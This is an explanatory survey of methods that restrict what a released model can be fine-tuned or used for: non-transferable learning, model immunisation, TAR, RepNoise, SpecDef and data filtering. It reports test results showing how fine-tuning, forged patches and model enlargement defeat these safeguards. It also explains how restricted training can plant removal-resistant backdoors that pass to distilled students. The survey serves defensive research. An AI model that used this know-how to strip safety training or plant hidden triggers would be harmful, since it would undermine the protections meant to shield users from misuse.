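*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains only a secret 70% of a language model's weights before publishing all of them. Anyone who fine-tunes the model without knowing which weights were trained will also disturb the untrained ones. The method needs no target data, but it only partly removes the benefit of fine-tuning. On a test of judging whether film reviews are positive, fine-tuning raised a small model's accuracy from about 51% to 76%, compared with 83% for a model trained normally.

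*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) directly increases the memory and computation that training needs, relative to normal use, by replacing some layers with deep stacks of small ones. This also slows normal use somewhat.

*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It examined four defences, including one based on the condition number, on image generation and classification. Protection often weakened sharply when fine-tuning differed from what the defender had anticipated. In many cases, the protected model relearned the restricted ability nearly as well as an unprotected one.

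## Can it prove ownership or limit a model to approved data?

In laboratory tests on image classifiers, non-transferable training has both proved ownership and limited models to approved data. Each use depends on a faint, secret patch that the owner adds to pictures. To prove ownership, the owner trains a model to fail on pictures that carry the patch. To limit a model to approved data, the owner trains it to work only on pictures from the intended domain that carry the patch.

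### Recognising a stolen copy

Suppose the wildlife park suspects that a rival's online camel classifier is a copy of its own. The park can't inspect the rival's weights, but it can submit pictures and read the labels. Before releasing its model, the park trained it with plain pictures as the source domain and the same pictures with a patch as the target domain. It now submits each picture with and without the patch. An independent classifier should label both versions about equally well, while a copy should fail on the patched ones.

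Wang and colleagues proposed this use, called ownership verification, along with the original method. Earlier watermarking methods also trained models to respond unusually to marked pictures, but further training often removed the watermark. Wang and colleagues think models forget such watermarks because they memorise them separately from their main task. They expected their own watermark to last longer because the model's failure on marked pictures depends on features of the whole target domain, which have little connection with the features used for the main task.

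They tried six ways of removing the mark: four kinds of fine-tuning or retraining, overwriting it with another watermark, and pruning. The table gives accuracy without the patch and then with it, except in the fourth column, which gives the range of accuracy with the patch after the six attempts. The 2024 columns come from Hong and colleagues, who repeated the test with H-NTL but did not try to remove the mark.

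| Pictures | Ordinary, 2022 | Original method | Patched, after removal attempts | Ordinary, 2024 | H-NTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5 / 99.5 | 98.9 / 10.2 | 9.9–11.0 | 98.8 / 98.5 | 98.6 / 10.6 |
| SYN-D | 96.8 / 87.4 | 96.5 / 11.6 | 11.0–13.3 | 96.3 / 95.9 | 96.1 / 9.5 |
| CIFAR10 | 89.2 / 81.7 | 88.9 / 14.8 | 12.9–15.0 | 86.5 / 60.2 | 87.9 / 8.9 |
| STL10 | 87.0 / 85.0 | 86.2 / 14.9 | 11.7–13.9 | 88.1 / 82.0 | 89.5 / 10.9 |
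| VisDA | 92.8 / 91.7 | 92.4 / 15.4 | 14.5–16.3 | 93.4 / 92.2 | 95.1 / 8.3 |

(The H-NTL paper's column headings give the two figures in the opposite order, but its text makes clear which is which.)

None of the six attempts raised accuracy on patched pictures above 16.3%. Pruning mostly made the stolen model less useful to the thief, cutting accuracy on unpatched SVHN pictures from 89.0% to 56.7%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (2025) reports that a later attack designed for non-transferable models restored target accuracy with less than 10% of the source data.

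The mark is harder to remove for a thief who doesn't know the patch, because the thief has no patched pictures to train on and can't check whether the mark is gone. But the owner loses this advantage when testing a suspected copy, because the test requires sending patched pictures to whoever runs the copy.

### Fainter patches

A fainter patch is harder for a thief to spot and less likely to disturb an unrelated model, but it also makes the two domains harder to separate. Hong and colleagues varied the patch's strength from 20 to 100 on their scale. As the patch became fainter, the original method lowered accuracy on patched pictures less and less, while H-NTL was much less affected. On STL10, however, H-NTL's accuracy on unpatched pictures was lower with the faintest patch, at 83.6% for strength 20 compared with 88.3% for strength 60.

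The patch can also disturb a model that wasn't copied more than intended. In the 2024 test, an ordinary CIFAR10 model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 60.2% on patched pictures. The H-NTL model scored only 8.9% on them, so a short test would tell the two apart. Suppose the owner submits twenty patched pictures and calls the model a copy if it labels at most five correctly. If errors on different pictures are independent, this rule would wrongly flag the ordinary model about 0.2% of the time and miss the H-NTL model less than 1% of the time.

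### What a failed test proves

A model that fails on the patch is unusual, but it is not necessarily a copy. Another owner might have restricted it for unrelated reasons. Slight noise can make a restricted model fail on its own source images, so such a model might also fail on a patch that was not in its training data.

The owner could check by submitting pictures with different patches of the same strength. If the model fails on those too, its failure is weak evidence of who trained it. But a genuine copy might also fail on them, and the published tests don't show how often this would happen because they compare restricted models only with ordinary ones.

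Someone could also falsely claim to own a model. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that makes an existing model fail on most pictures. A dishonest claimant could compute one for somebody else's model and present it as a secret patch. An honest owner would therefore need to prove they chose the patch before the model's release, for example by depositing it with a third party beforehand.

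### Serving only stamped pictures

Wang and colleagues call the second use applicability authorisation. The source domain now consists of source pictures with the patch. The target domain includes the same pictures without it, and stand-ins from the original method's generator, with and without the patch. Training on patched stand-ins is meant to stop the patch from unlocking the model for every kind of picture.

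The table shows the results for digits. "Elsewhere" covers the other nine combinations: the source digits without the patch, and the four other digit sets with and without it.

| Source, with patch | Original: authorised | Original: average elsewhere | Original: highest elsewhere | H-NTL: authorised | H-NTL: highest elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% | 13.0% | 17.7% | 98.2% | 12.3% |
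| USPS | 98.9% | 9.1% | 10.4% | 99.2% | 17.2% |
| SVHN | 88.9% | 10.6% | 12.9% | 88.3% | 18.8% |
| MNIST-M | 90.6% | 19.2% | 42.7% | 92.2% | 20.3% |
| SYN-D | 95.8% | 13.6% | 33.7% | 94.4% | 29.5% |

The highest accuracy on unapproved data was 42.7%, from a model meant for patched MNIST-M digits that was given patched MNIST digits. Wang and colleagues think this is low enough to discourage users. It is still more than four times chance, though less than half of an ordinary model's accuracy. H-NTL lowered the accuracy in the same test to 20.3%. With natural images, H-NTL scored 87.4% on patched CIFAR10 and averaged 9.7% on unpatched CIFAR10 and both versions of STL10.

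### If somebody copies the patch

Wang and colleagues left the question of whether others could forge the patch to future work, but their results partly answer it. Someone with pictures from the source domain would need only the patch to get accurate results. The MNIST-M model scored 25.6% on MNIST-M digits without the patch and 90.6% with it. A copied patch usually helps little on pictures from other domains, but there are exceptions. Adding it to MNIST digits raised the same model's accuracy from 9.5% to 42.7%.

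Keeping the patch secret is difficult because every approved picture carries it. If the park stamps the pictures itself, customers have to send it every picture first. If customers do the stamping, they can stamp any picture they like, including one from a zoo. If the patch is the same each time, anyone who sees a picture before and after stamping can work out what changed.

In *LymphNode*, Pei, Liu and Liu (2026) measured how easily an attacker could forge fixed marks. They trained two models to work properly only on marked pictures, then tested two forging methods, giving the attacker 500 pairs of pictures with and without the mark. Both methods succeeded every time when the mark was a small visible square. With a faint pattern across the whole picture, one method always failed and the other succeeded 23.8% of the time. Neither model used non-transferable training, but a fixed patch has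 the same weakness however the model learned to recognise it. Wang and colleagues suggest combining their method with cryptography, which could in principle tie each mark to the picture that carries it.

### Adding a lock to a finished model

LymphNode, Pei and colleagues' method, adds a fixed pattern of noise to a model's internal features without retraining the model. The noise is chosen to cause as many errors as possible, and LymphNode cancels it only when a picture carries a valid credential.

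The credential is a secret string of 32 bits. The lock looks at 32 chosen values in the output of the network's first layer and reads one bit b from each value y:

$$b=\lfloor |y|\cdot 2^6\rfloor \bmod 2$$

If y is 0.42, multiplying by 64 gives 26.88, which rounds down to 26, an even number, so the bit is 0. If y is 0.43, the result rounds down from 27.52 to 27, an odd number, so the bit is 1. Tiny changes to the picture can therefore set all 32 bits. An unmarked picture would match all 32 by chance about once in 4.3 billion tries. The necessary changes differ from picture to picture, and both forging methods failed every time against this credential.

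A ResNet-18 network with this lock scored 94.5% on CIFAR10 pictures that carried the credential. Without the credential, accuracy was 88.6% when the noise affected 20% of the feature channels and 13.6% when it affected 60%. Pei and colleagues needed only 50 to 100 pictures to compute effective noise. The lock also hindered an attacker who tried to train a copy from the model's answers. After 50,000 queries, the copy scored 85.2% if the original was unprotected and 15.3% if it had the lock.

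These results assume that the attacker can send pictures to the model but can't read or change its weights. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that somebody with full access could find the lock and bypass it. Even ordinary fine-tuning on 10% of the training data raised accuracy on pictures without the credential to 52.5%. LymphNode therefore offers little protection against someone who already has the weights, which is the kind of thief non-transferable learning was designed to stop. It also doesn't limit the model to one domain, since an authorised user can add the credential to any picture.

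### Recoding the data for one model

*Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) protects data instead of a model. For example, a hospital could recode each scan as a *non-transferable example*, which only its chosen diagnostic model can use. This would prevent anyone who obtains the files from analysing them with another model.

The method relies on input changes that barely affect the output of a network's first layer. Suppose that layer adds the values of two pixels, x₁ + x₂. Raising the first pixel by 5 and lowering the second by 5 leaves the sum unchanged. But if another model's first layer computes x₁ + ½x₂, the same change raises its output by 2.5.

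Real first layers have many such directions. Let W be the matrix of the chosen model's first-layer weights. The data owner uses a standard decomposition of W to find the directions that it scales by at most a small factor τ, then adds random noise δ along those directions only. This guarantees that

$$\|W\delta\|\le\tau\,\|\delta\|$$

so even strong noise has little effect on the chosen model. Other models have different insensitive directions, and the noise disrupts them. It can also make the picture unreadable to people.

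The ImageNet tests used each of five networks in turn as the chosen model. Four lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy on recoded pictures, while the fifth fell from 80.9% to 71.7%. No other network scored above 12.9% on pictures recoded for the chosen one, and most scored close to zero. The method also worked on models that answer questions about pictures. On the MMBench test, recoding lowered the score of the chosen model, InternVL3-1B, from 72.7% to 72.6%, and that of another model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 78.8% to 18.3%.

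Wang, Ma and colleagues also let an attacker fine-tune networks on recoded CIFAR10 pictures with their correct labels. After three passes, all five networks were still near chance. But three passes is a short test, and the networks might learn to classify the pictures with longer training. The recoded pictures must still contain the class information, because the chosen model can classify them.

The data owner needs access to the chosen model's first-layer weights, which its provider may not want to share. The model must also stay private, because anyone who has it can use the data.

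The three approaches to limiting use protect different things against different people:

| Approach | What it protects | Against whom | What must stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability authorisation | A model | People who run the model on unapproved pictures | The patch |
| LymphNode | A model | People who can query the model but not open it | The 32-bit key and the weights |
| Non-transferable examples | Data | People who run other models on the released data | The chosen model and the noise directions |

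### Hidden triggers

The patch that identifies a stolen model is also a backdoor, a hidden pattern that changes a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues warn that a malicious trainer could use their method to plant one and then release the model. Someone who tested the model on clean pictures would see nothing wrong, because accuracy without the patch was within 1.3 points of ordinary training in all eight of their ownership tests. The backdoor's resistance to the six removal methods they tried would then be harmful, because a cautious user might try the same methods to clean a downloaded model.

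Wang, Ma and colleagues note that non-transferable examples could hide data from auditors or stop legitimate systems from working together. If somebody sends a recoded picture to the wrong model by mistake, the model may also return a wrong answer without warning.

### Teachers that mislead their students

Restricted models can also interfere with distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs, as in H-NTL's second stage. People use distillation to make a large model smaller or to steal one. If the original training data is unavailable, the student can learn from images produced by a generator.

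Hong, Chen and colleagues found that this data-free distillation often works poorly when the teacher is a non-transferable model. One teacher scored 92.7% on CIFAR10, its source, and about 10% on STL10, its target. Three distillation methods produced students that scored 42.7%, 10.6% and 9.9% on CIFAR10. The students also inherited the teacher's failure on STL10.

The problem starts with the generator, which is trained to make pictures on which the student and teacher disagree. As the student learns the source domain, the largest disagreements remain on pictures that resemble the target, so the generator produces more of them. Many methods also make the artificial pictures match feature statistics stored in the teacher, which come from both domains. The student then has to learn correct behaviour and deliberate failure from the same mixture of pictures.

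This gives an owner a defence against copying. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, had already built a "nasty teacher" for that purpose. It usually gives the right label but assigns misleading probabilities to the wrong ones. On CIFAR-100, a small student scored 71.2% without a teacher, 74.2% with an ordinary teacher and 64.5% with a nasty one. A nasty teacher misleads students even on the original training pictures, but a non-transferable teacher gives normal answers on source pictures, so a thief with enough of them could probably get around this defence.

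The same effect harms anyone who legitimately wants to shrink a downloaded model, and a backdoor can also pass to the student. Hong, Chen and colleagues trained CIFAR10 teachers to give one chosen label to every picture with a faint blended pattern. Students trained from these teachers scored between 50.5% and 70.6% on clean pictures but gave the chosen label to nearly all pictures with the pattern.

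Their remedy uses the asymmetry they found with adversarial attacks. The student learns from the artificial pictures on which a small change easily alters the teacher's prediction, as it does on source pictures, and learns to disagree with the teacher on the rest. In the STL10 experiment, the remedy raised the students' CIFAR10 accuracy to between 58.6% and 69.7%, still more than twenty points below the teacher's. It also weakened the backdoor that uses the blended pattern, which still worked on between 10.2% and 43.1% of pictures.

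## Could it prevent misuse of language and image-generating models?

To prevent misuse of language models, Hong, Xiang and Liu suggest using alignment data, which usually pairs dangerous requests with refusals, as the source domain. The target domain would be harmful data, which pairs such requests with real answers. They say all existing non-transferable learning methods would then apply, but their own experiments cover only image classifiers. Other researchers have built safeguards for language models with the same aim. These slow harmful fine-tuning, but in tests published in 2026 many failed within about a hundred training steps.

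### Dangerous content can take any style

H-NTL was designed for cases like the wildlife park and the zoo, where the same animals appear against different backgrounds. But harmful text usually differs from harmless text in its content, and the same hazardous knowledge can appear in a textbook, a chat message or a poem.

Suppose a student revising for a laboratory safety exam asks a chatbot which gas bleach and ammonia produce and how it harms the lungs. An attacker who wants to poison somebody asks the same thing in crude slang. A model restricted to the student's style of writing would answer the student and fail the attacker, who could then get the answer by copying the student's wording. A model without the facts couldn't help the attacker, but it couldn't warn the student either.

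If both people type the same question, the model can't tell them apart. When the source and target data are identical and both terms use the same loss L, the general objective of non-transferable learning becomes

$$\min_\theta\;(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[L]$$

With λ below 1, the model learns to answer both people. With λ above 1, it learns to fail both.

Hong, Xiang and Liu's version avoids this contradiction because the same request can appear in both domains with different answers, and the model can learn to prefer the refusal. But the model would then refuse the student too, and learning to refuse doesn't remove the facts from its weights. Removing them is difficult because harmless and harmful answers require the same skills, such as arithmetic and predicting how chemicals react.

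A language model also has no fixed set of classes, so its written answers have no chance level of accuracy. It can fail by refusing, producing gibberish or stating something false. UNTL did restrict a text model, but that model only chose among three labels.

Researchers often get around this with multiple-choice tests. One common test, WMDP-Bio, covers biology that serves as a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46%, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology.

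They also tried teaching models false facts, the nearest equivalent of training on wrong labels, by mixing documents containing deliberately false biology into the last phase of training. This worked no better than leaving the real documents out, and it often raised the models' scores. The false documents may have helped the models exploit hints in the questions by making them more familiar with biological language.

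### Noise and simulated attacks

Representation noising (RepNoise), which Rosati and colleagues introduced in 2024, is similar to non-transferable representation learning. It trains a language model's internal vectors for harmful text to resemble random noise, while preserving its behaviour on harmless text. Pure noise would meet H-NTL's condition that target representations carry no information about the right answer. But as with pictures, further training can rebuild useful representations from the input.

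Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR (short for "tampering attack resistance"), simulates fine-tuning during training, as SOPHON does. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give an objective equivalent to:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(f_{a(\theta)})\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{text}}(f_\theta)+\|h_\theta-h_{\theta_0}\|^2\big]$$

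Here a is a simulated attack drawn from a set A, and a(θ) is the model's weights after that attack. The first part, the loss L_TR, is low if the attacked model is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer. The second part, computed on harmless text, combines the ordinary loss for predicting text with a penalty for moving the internal vectors h away from those of the original model, whose weights are θ₀.

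SOPHON trains the attacked model to fail, whereas TAR trains it to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparisons because it takes so much computation and because in earlier tests it had made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

### How badly conditioned features slow training

Model immunisation also tries to make a released model hard to fine-tune for one purpose but easy for others. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* analyses a simple case in which the attacker freezes the feature extractor and trains a new linear layer on top.

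Let w₁ and w₂ be the distances of two of that layer's weights from their best values, and suppose the loss is

$$L=\tfrac12\big(\sigma_1 w_1^2+\sigma_2 w_2^2\big),$$

where σ₁ is the larger curvature and σ₂ the smaller. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w₁ by 1 − ησ₁ and w₂ by 1 − ησ₂. If η is larger than 2/σ₁, w₁ grows at every step and training diverges. The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate for both weights.

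With η = 1/σ₁, the first step brings w₁ to zero, but each step only multiplies w₂ by 1 − σ₂/σ₁, or 1 − 1/κ, where κ is the condition number. After ten steps, 6% of the error in w₂ remains if κ is 4, and 52% remains if κ is 16.

The feature extractor can change κ because it determines the curvatures. For a linear extractor θ and a squared-error loss, the matrix of curvatures, called the Hessian, is

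$$H=\theta^\top K\theta,\qquad K=X^\top X,$$

where X contains the data and K describes how much the data vary in each direction. Suppose the harmful data vary four times as much in the first direction as in the second, and the harmless data do the reverse. Both tasks then start with κ = 4. If the extractor doubles the first feature, the curvature in that direction is multiplied by four:

| Task | Curvatures before | κ before | Curvatures after | κ after |
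|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 and 1 | 4 | 16 and 1 | 16 |
| Harmless | 1 and 4 | 4 | 4 and 4 | 1 |

The harmful task is now harder to learn and the harmless one easier. But if both kinds of data varied in the same way, any such rescaling would change both condition numbers equally. More generally, the paper shows a mathematical version of the problem of shared skills, in which no extractor can maximise κ for one task and minimise it for the other if their main directions of variation align.

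The training objective adds two terms to the ordinary loss on the harmless task. One raises κ for the harmful task and the other lowers it for the harmless one. In tests on larger networks, the harmless task was ImageNet, and photographs of car models stood in for harmful data. For a ResNet-18 network, κ rose to 2.4 times its original value on the cars and fell to 0.7 times on ImageNet, while ImageNet accuracy dropped from 68.2% to 62.4%. For a vision transformer, κ rose to 7.9 times its original value on the cars, and ImageNet accuracy rose by one point.

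The number of steps needed to reduce the error in the flat direction grows roughly in proportion to κ. By this measure, an attacker would need about 2.4 or 8 times as many steps, which would slow the attack but hardly prevent it.

### From slow weights to slow learning

Most of the harmful learning can also happen quickly despite a high condition number. In the example with curvatures 16 and 1, suppose both weights start at a distance of 1 from their best values, which gives a loss of 8.5. One step removes the error in the steep direction and lowers the loss by 95%, to 0.44, even though the other weight is still far from its best value.

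This is why Nguyen and colleagues also try to make the harmful loss flat around the released weights. A small step of length ρ down the harmful gradient lowers the harmful loss by about ρ‖∇L‖, and their method, BECON, penalises that drop. The full Hessian of a language model would be far too large to compute, so they estimate the largest and smallest curvatures from the gradients of small groups of examples.

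They tested each part on Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples, most of them mathematics problems but 20% of them harmful. With ordinary safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts after this fine-tuning. Changing the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, flattening the loss alone to 10.4%, and doing both to 3.7%. Changing the condition number alone therefore helped much less than the linear theory might suggest.

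Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, doubt that flattening the loss is enough to protect a model, because a flatter loss lets an attacker take larger steps. Nguyen and colleagues' results are consistent with this doubt, since when the fine-tuning data was entirely harmful, BECON held harmful answers to 1% at low learning rates, but they exceeded 50% at the highest ones.

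Rosati and colleagues' own method, SpecDef, makes the loss extremely steep. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by 10,000 or more. These values measure how strongly each matrix can stretch a vector. SpecDef then adds layers that cancel the change, so the model's answers stay the same, but ordinary fine-tuning makes the model collapse. In a test of relearning hazardous biology, the model collapsed within about ten steps at all five learning rates tried.

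This kind of protection has a proven limit. An attacker who understands it can restore fast training by making the model larger. The extra size grows only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier, so raising the multiplier from a thousand to a million would roughly double the extra size the attacker needs. The proof covers a broad class of methods that slow training by raising curvature, including SpecDef.

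### How much further training the safeguards withstood

In *TamperBench*, the most extensive of the recent tests, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined 21 open-weight language models (models whose weights anyone can download), five of which had extra protection. They tried nine kinds of tampering and searched for effective settings for each, but rejected any result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%.

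They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 by how willing, specific and convincing the answers were. Tampering could push every model above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model unprotected, but even before tampering it reduced the model's general score from about 45% to 18%. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

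The protections did better against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, it lowered one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster and TAR both failed against the full attack, even after tuning.

TamperBench measures whether a model will comply with harmful requests. Rosati and colleagues used WMDP-Bio to measure how quickly models relearn knowledge. The table shows the average number of steps needed to exceed 60% accuracy. It omits the lowest of their five learning rates, at which none of the three protected models reached 60% within 510 steps.

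| Model | Accuracy before | Steps to exceed 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no added protection | 48.2% | 10–30 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 30–40 |
| RMU, an unlearning method | 25.9% | 23–40 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66–126 |

Of these, the model protected with TAR took the most steps to retrain, but 126 steps still take little compute. The unprotected model also started closer to the threshold, which explains part of the difference between it and the others.

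Nguyen and colleagues looked at much longer training. They fine-tuned protected versions of Llama-2-7B on harmful examples alone and measured the share of malicious prompts that received harmful answers:

| Passes over the data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

BECON had the lowest score after five passes and RepNoise had the lowest after twenty, but all three ended above 50%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. BECON also lowered scores by about four points on each of two tests of science questions and everyday reasoning.

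These results are much weaker than the claims often made for new defences. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best result in independent tests was several hundred.

### Image generators

Model immunisation began with image generators. Zheng and Yeh's 2024 method, IMMA, simulates fine-tuning on an unwanted concept and adjusts the released weights so that such fine-tuning works badly, much as SOPHON does.

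Rosati and colleagues tested IMMA on Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, after another method had removed the model's ability to produce nudity. They then fine-tuned the model to restore that ability and generated 205 pictures. On average, 119 contained nudity without IMMA and 62 with it. IMMA roughly halved the number, but that would barely hinder an attacker who can generate as many pictures as they like.

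In another test, the unwanted ability was imitating Van Gogh's paintings. The style should be removed while the content, such as a field or a face, remains, so H-NTL's treatment of style and content would have to be reversed. IMMA failed within ten passes of fine-tuning, whereas SpecDef kept the pictures unlike Van Gogh's for all fifty.

### Leaving the material out of training

All these methods start with a model that has already learned the unwanted material. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed it from the data before training. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some with and some without documents that might teach hazardous biology.

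Their filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". In the two-stage version, a small language model then decides which flagged documents to remove. The stricter version removes all of them, about 8% of the pretraining data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as more than ten times the resistance of the existing safeguards they compared. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the hazardous knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

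Rosati and colleagues got a much weaker result for the strictly filtered model. Its WMDP-Bio score rose from 40.8% to over 60% after about 126 steps at one learning rate, but only to 47.6% after 510 steps at a lower rate. At the higher rate, TAR lasted 66 steps and RepNoise 33, so the filtered model still lasted roughly two to four times as long. The two groups may have measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues used only questions that other models couldn't guess from the options, or scored each answer without showing the options together. On the full WMDP-Bio test, a model could gain several points by learning to exploit hints.

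Filtering whole documents from the training data also removes harmless text and can miss a dangerous sentence in a harmless article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore removed individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about 1/30. The models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly lower than normal on biology, the closest subject they were meant to keep.

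The effect of token filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging because dangerous models are likely to be much larger than these. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore the largest model's medical ability to normal after token filtering as after RMU. The filtered model could also still recognise medical questions. After training to refuse them, it did so twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary requests.

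Filtering training data works better for removing facts than for changing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text sometimes made other researchers' models easier to manipulate. They suggest that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or compliant, whereas detailed scientific facts come from a small share of documents. A filtered model can also use hazardous information in the prompt. Circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of defences they tried withstood both fine-tuning and hazardous information in the prompt.

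This last weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting the model consult a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. The chemistry student's university could then vouch for the student, which solves a problem that training alone can't.

### Is a safeguard worth having if it only raises the cost?

One argument in favour is that many people weaken a model by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Rosati and colleagues think methods that slow training are worthwhile against such accidents, though these methods offer little security against a skilled attacker. The case is also stronger for a company that runs fine-tuning as a service, because it can limit how long customers train and which settings they use.

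Cost can hinder even deliberate misuse, but computing time is a small part of it. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and they acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could cheaply run thousands more. They think good data may be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and actually dangerous material would require rarer expertise. It is unknown how much of this material an attacker would need.

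The opposing argument is that a weak safeguard can make a release look safer than it is. A company might publish a dangerous model because its safeguard survived the company's own tests. If someone finds a stronger attack a month later, the company can't recall the weights people have already downloaded. The work needed to remove the safeguard also protects less than it seems to, because one person can do it and share the retrained model with everyone else.

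How strong a safeguard must be depends on whether the developer would release the model without it. If so, even a safeguard that lasts only a hundred training steps is useful because it prevents some accidents, provided it doesn't damage ordinary use as badly as TAR did. If the safeguard is the reason for releasing the model, it has to withstand attackers who choose their own data, settings and training time. No safeguard added after pretraining has met that standard in these tests. Filtering the pretraining data has come closest, but only for knowledge that an attacker can't look up and paste into the prompt.
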